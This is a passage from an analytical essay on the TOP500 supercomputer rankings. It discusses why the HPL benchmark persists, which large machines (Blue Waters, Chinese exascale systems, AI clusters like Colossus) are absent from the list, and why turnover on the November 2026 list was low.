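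Before Aurora was complete, TOP500 repeated a forecast that the system would exceed Frontier with an Rpeak of 2 exaflop/s. Aurora's Rpeak came close to that figure and was well above the 1.68 exaflop/s then listed for Frontier, but Aurora has never beaten Frontier on Rmax.

El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore, had a much simpler start, going straight to first place at SC24 with 1.742 exaflop/s. Even so, its 1.809 exaflop/s at SC25 was a new measurement with 2.7% more listed cores, and it had no HPCG result when it first led the list. That result came in June 2025. The announcement gives the score as both 17.41 and 17.1 petaflop/s, and one passage lists Fugaku's as 16 teraflop/s, a thousand times too low, so it's worth checking announced figures against the tables.

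### Why HPL has survived

Dongarra and Heroux valued HPL as a record of historical trends, a stress test for new machines and a way to explain supercomputing to outsiders, and they never wanted to abolish it. HPCG's owners likewise describe their test as an alternative ranking, not a replacement.

The historical record is the best of these reasons. LineShine's score is 125 times Titan's, and both machines did the same kind of calculation in the same precision. No HPCG series goes back as far, and HPL-MxP has already had to change its rules on precision. A constant test also shows when growth changes pace. At ISC 2024, Strohmaier said that performance growth had been slowing since 2017 and that nobody should expect a ten-exaflop/s system by 2030 (Shah, 2024, *ISC 2024 Takeaways*). But the series describes only one kind of computing. Between June 2024 and June 2026, the top HPL score rose by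 82% and the top HPCG score by 38%.

Kathy Yelick, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made a similar distinction in her keynote at that conference. She likes the TOP500 as a history of the field but doesn't think laboratories should use it to decide which machines to buy, and she objects more strongly to using it to design them. This seems right, because a laboratory that mostly runs sparse simulations would learn more from HPCG, and more still from timing its own programs.

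The stress test matters most for a machine like Aurora, whose GPUs were a new design that nobody had used at this scale. Rick Stevens of Argonne told the same conference that his team had to learn how to get good performance from each GPU while finding faults across the whole system. Long HPL runs helped them find unreliable parts and work toward a target for the average time between failures. That work helps users whose simulations run for days, even if their programs never come near the HPL speed.

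The list's publication dates add pressure on laboratories. In 2022 the team installing Frontier made a last-minute effort to reach one exaflop/s in time for the ISC list, and Argonne, Intel and HPE technicians were working on Aurora ahead of SC23, according to insideHPC (2023). A fixed date can speed up repairs, but it also gives laboratories a reason to submit whatever part of a machine works by then.

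## Machines that the list does not show

Entering the TOP500 is voluntary. Its publication dates put pressure on laboratories that want a rank, but owners who don't want one can ignore them. Some owners of very large machines have chosen not to enter them, which distorts the list's picture of countries and industries.

### Blue Waters

In November 2012, when Titan took first place, the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois announced that it would not enter its new machine, Blue Waters, in that list or any later one. William Kramer, the project's deputy director, explained the decision in *Top problems with the TOP500* (2012).

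Kramer's main objection, which Dongarra and Heroux also raised the following year, was that HPL is a poor guide to performance on most scientific programs. He preferred composite scores based on the run times of a varied set of complete applications. He also complained that owners had listed machines still being assembled at the factory, months before any scientist could use them. Because the list gives no prices, he thought it measured a site's funding at least as much as the quality of the machine's design.

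Kramer's most concrete argument was that, for the same money, NCSA could have bought three or four times the peak speed of Blue Waters by using only GPU nodes, with very little memory and storage. He thought that machine would almost certainly have topped the list for quite a while, but that many science teams would have struggled to program it. Nobody can test this claim, and Kramer had a decision to defend. Still, Titan's high score with its whole matrix on the GPUs makes the claim believable, and the early entries of Sierra and Aurora support his complaint about unfinished machines. His point about prices matters a lot to buyers, but less to people who only want to know how much computing power exists.

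The refusal left outsiders with no HPL score for comparing Blue Waters with Titan, although NCSA's *Blue Waters history* reports that one application sustained 2.2 petaflop/s. Kramer added that many government and industry sites already stayed off the list without announcing it, so the list had gaps of unknown size long before the AI boom.

### China's absence and return

In November 2019 China had 227 of the 500 systems and the United States had 118, according to the technology site CDRinfo. By June 2026 China had 30 and the United States had 162, according to the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026).

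Accounts differ on when China withdrew from the list. *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (Balci, 2026) dates China's last new submission to 2016, but that can't be right, because the number of Chinese systems on the list was still rising in 2019. *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) says China stopped submitting its fastest systems around 2021, which fits the numbers better.

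Research papers provide the best evidence of machines missing from the list. Around SC21, scientists competing for the Gordon Bell Prize, which ACM awards each year for outstanding uses of supercomputers, described work on two Chinese machines that specialists believe were exascale. They were OceanLight, the successor to Sunway TaihuLight, and Tianhe-3, from China's National University of Defense Technology. Neither has ever appeared on the list. Such papers are good evidence that a machine exists and can run a program on a huge number of processors, but they don't include an HPL score, so the rank either machine would have taken is unknown.

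The usual explanation is that Chinese centers wanted to avoid American sanctions. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers in China have told Dongarra they had no permission to enter their machines. This is secondhand, but it comes from the person who collects the results. Lockwood (2026) reports in *ISC'26 recap* that James Lin, of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, matched Chinese entries on the TOP500 with institutions on the Entity List in a talk at ISC 2026. American firms may not supply organizations on this US government list without a license.

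Lin's comparison doesn't establish that a TOP500 entry caused the sanctions. The largest supercomputing centers would have attracted Washington's attention anyway, and most of them were also on the list. But believing in the connection would have been enough to affect the Chinese authorities' decisions, so the explanation remains fairly plausible even if the TOP500 played no part in the sanctions.

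LineShine's entry in June 2026 fits this account. Its designers used Chinese processors and a Chinese network, so they had less to lose from an export ban. Dongarra heard in China that they had built it without government money and therefore felt free to submit. This claim is weaker, because the machine stands in a national supercomputing center and nobody at ISC named its sponsor. Lockwood also heard that the designers had to fight officials for permission. If so, the entry may reflect one team's persistence rather than a new national policy.

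The November list partly supports that reading. LineShine kept first place, but TOP500 noted that "no other big system from China was reported". ServerNews found one smaller new entry, a China Telecom cloud system with Chinese Hygon processors and MetaX accelerators. Like LineShine, it depends little on American suppliers. OceanLight and Tianhe-3 were still missing.

### Counting AI clusters

The largest gap in the list today is AI clusters, groups of linked accelerators that companies build mainly to train or run AI models. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues tried to count them for the research organization Epoch AI in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). They searched company announcements, existing databases and the TOP500 itself. They included a system if it stood on one campus, used chips suited to training AI and, when it started up, had at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI machine.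 They found 501 systems from 2019 to early 2025 and another 225 from earlier years.

The researchers calculated a system's speed by multiplying its number of chips by the manufacturer's peak speed per chip, usually in 16-bit arithmetic. The result is similar to Rpeak, but at a lower precision. This method requires no benchmark run, so they could include companies that would never submit one, but they couldn't check how fast a cluster ran in practice.

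Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of the leading AI machines grew 2.5-fold each year. About half of the growth came from using more chips and half from using better ones. They cite growth of 1.45-fold a year for the fastest machine on the TOP500 between 1994 and 2023. In 2019 Summit was both first on the TOP500 and the most powerful AI machine in their dataset. By March 2025 the most powerful AI machine was Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 NVIDIA chips owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. It cost about $7 billion and needed about 300 megawatts. El Capitan, then first on the TOP500, had 22% of Colossus's 16-bit speed.

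Companies owned about 40% of the computing power in the dataset in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The United States had roughly 75% of the total and China 15%.

These shares come from a dataset that Pilz and colleagues estimate covers 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, based on a comparison with chip production. It includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. Since governments publish more about their machines than companies do, the true private share is probably above 80%. Changes in each country's share over time are less reliable. China's share appeared to reach 40% in early 2022, but Pilz and colleagues can't tell whether that was real or an effect of the missing data.

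Epoch AI's more recent estimates cover the world's stock of AI chips rather than individual clusters. The Chinese journalist 翁 (2026) reports in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* ("All-CPU Chinese supercomputer LineShine stays first in the world") that Epoch AI puts this stock at more than 15 million H100 equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100 accelerators that would have the same AI performance. Five American cloud companies controlled about 71% of the total at the end of 2025. The amount the industry added each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year.

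### Why AI companies rarely submit

Microsoft's Eagle, part of its Azure cloud, is the best-known exception and ranks seventh with 561.2 petaflop/s. TOP500 appears to count each of a GPU's main computing units as a core, and an H100 has 132 of them. On that basis, Eagle's 2,073,600 cores correspond to 1,800 servers with two 48-core processors and eight H100s each, or 14,400 GPUs in all. That is about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate of the world total. Balci lists other AI operators with entries, including Nebius, Core42 and SoftBank. Several rent out computing power, so their customers might notice a rank.

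A company that trains its own models has less to gain from a high rank. A laboratory can show its rank to the politicians and agencies that fund it, whereas xAI has no such funders to impress with an FP64 score. Secrecy is another likely reason, since an HPL entry reveals the type of chip and roughly how many there are. But secrecy can't explain every absence, because Colossus stayed off the list even though its size was public.

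Machine time is a weaker reason for staying off the list than it seems. On 100,000 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, a matrix filling 80% of that memory would have an N of about 28 million. At Eagle's speed per GPU, the run would take a little over an hour. Colossus cost about $35,000 per chip, or roughly $1 for each hour of a four-year life, so the run would use up only about $100,000 worth of hardware. The preparation would cost far more, because engineers would have to tune the program, find faulty parts and repeat failed runs while the cluster's owner waited to train models on it. *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) calls running HPL on such clusters "a distraction", which is probably a better explanation.

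### 100,000 H100s in two precisions

NVIDIA lists the H100's peak speed as 67 teraflop/s in FP64 and 989 teraflop/s in 16-bit arithmetic. It also advertises a 16-bit figure twice as high, but that applies only when half the numbers are zero and the chip can skip them. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would therefore peak at 6.7 exaflop/s in FP64 and 99 exaflop/s in 16-bit arithmetic.

TOP500 lists El Capitan's FP64 peak as 2.82 exaflop/s, and the comparison with Colossus by Pilz and colleagues puts El Capitan's 16-bit peak at about 44 exaflop/s. The H100 cluster's peak would be more than twice as high in both precisions. HPL scores fall short of peak, so Eagle's result is a more realistic guide. Eagle reached 39 teraflop/s per H100. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would score 3.9 exaflop/s, well above LineShine's 2.198, and about 56,000 would match LineShine. A larger cluster would probably be slower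 per chip, but xAI could have taken first place with Colossus even after a large loss of speed.

The result changes with newer chips, which favor low-precision arithmetic. NVIDIA rates its Blackwell Ultra B300 at about 1.3 teraflop/s in FP64 but around 2,250 in 16-bit.

| Machine | Peak in FP64 (exaflop/s) | Peak in 16-bit (exaflop/s) |
|---|---:|---:|
| El Capitan | 2.8 | 44 |
| 100,000 H100s | 6.7 | 99 |
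| 100,000 B300s | 0.13 | 225 |

The B300 cluster would be about five times as fast as El Capitan in 16-bit arithmetic but less than a twentieth as fast in FP64. If it reached 75% of its FP64 peak on HPL, it would score just under 100 petaflop/s, a level that 27 systems exceeded in November. TOP500 bans emulation, so the owner couldn't use the cluster's fast low-precision units to make up the difference.

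Real entries show a milder version of this reversal. Judging by their core counts, SoftBank's CHIE-4 has 4,088 of NVIDIA's B200 chips, and ABCI 3.0 has 3,328 of the older H200. ABCI 3.0 is slightly ahead overall on HPL because it reaches about 44 teraflop/s per GPU, compared with 33 for CHIE-4. On HPL-MxP, CHIE-4 scored 3.3 exaflop/s, while ABCI 3.0 scored only 2.4, even with 8-bit arithmetic. An AI company choosing between the two chips would have little reason to care about the HPL result.

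For a time, US policy used the same kind of measure as Pilz and colleagues. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold for AI clusters at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, or 100 exaflop/s. The order didn't specify a precision, so the 100,000 H100s would have been just below the threshold in 16-bit arithmetic and far above it in 8-bit. The threshold didn't depend on an HPL score, so owners couldn't avoid the rule by declining to run the benchmark.

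### Reading the November 2026 turnover

In November 2026, 27 systems (5.4%) were new, the fewest in the list's history. At that rate, replacing all 500 would take more than nine years. The percentages in ServeTheHome's *November 2023 Top500 New Systems Analysis* (2023) imply between 45 and 49 new systems in November 2023. The top ten didn't change in November 2026, and the highest new entry was South Korea's HANGANG, in 12th place with 342.6 petaflop/s.

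The combined performance of the list rose by 4.4% to 19.57 exaflop/s, according to ServerNews. It had risen by 25% in the previous six months, but LineShine alone supplied well over half of that gain. Over the whole year the total grew by 31%, or 16% without LineShine, so one team's decision to submit accounted for about half of the annual growth.

The score needed for 500th place also rose, from 2.662 to 2.857 petaflop/s. TOP500 cited the higher thresholds as a sign that installed capability was still growing, but the rise at 500th place is weak evidence of this. Each faster newcomer pushes the slowest machine off the list, so the threshold goes up even when very few owners submit results. The 12% rise in the score needed for the top 50 is more informative, because it required new or improved machines well above the bottom of the list.

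The organizers say growth has moved to "AI factories". 翁, citing the technology site Network World, reports that the organizers also see a move from capability systems, built to run the largest single problems, to capacity systems, which handle many jobs at once. Epoch AI's figures leave little doubt that AI computing is growing much faster than the list, but they don't show that AI was the reason a university didn't buy a supercomputer in 2026.

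Turnover was already low before the AI boom. TOP500 (2020) reported a record low in November 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* traces the slowdown back to 2008 and attributes it to the end of Dennard scaling, the trend by which smaller transistors used proportionately less power and could run faster without overheating. Once new chips improved more slowly, owners had less reason to replace old ones. In June 2026, 62 systems still used NVIDIA's Ampere chips, which date from 2020. Some of those systems may still be on the list because few new ones have entered it, so their presence is only partial evidence that machines are being used for longer.

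High prices and scarce chips may also have delayed purchases. AI companies compete with laboratories for the same accelerators and memory, and 翁 expects that competition to get worse. This explanation fits the timing of the latest fall, but the list contains no prices or delivery dates that could confirm it.

Missing submissions explain more than any of these, at least for the absolute number. KAIROS, a French machine that ranked 446th in June, scored 3.05 petaflop/s with just 64 of NVIDIA's GH200 chips, each of which combines a processor and a GPU. That score would still have been enough to make the list in November. With millions of comparable accelerators in service, the world must have gained far more than 27 machines of that size in six months, but most of their owners didn't submit a result.

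Voluntary submission doesn't explain the drop since 2023, because owners were free to stay out then too. ServeTheHome was already describing "waning interest from submitters" that year. The most plausible explanation is that fewer traditional centers are buying new machines, while AI companies, which buy most of the new hardware, seldom submit theirs. The November edition was also the first since the move to ACM, and some submissions could have been lost in the handover, though nobody has reported that. If turnover recovers in June 2027 while AI companies are still buying on the same scale, the organizers' explanation will look less convincing.
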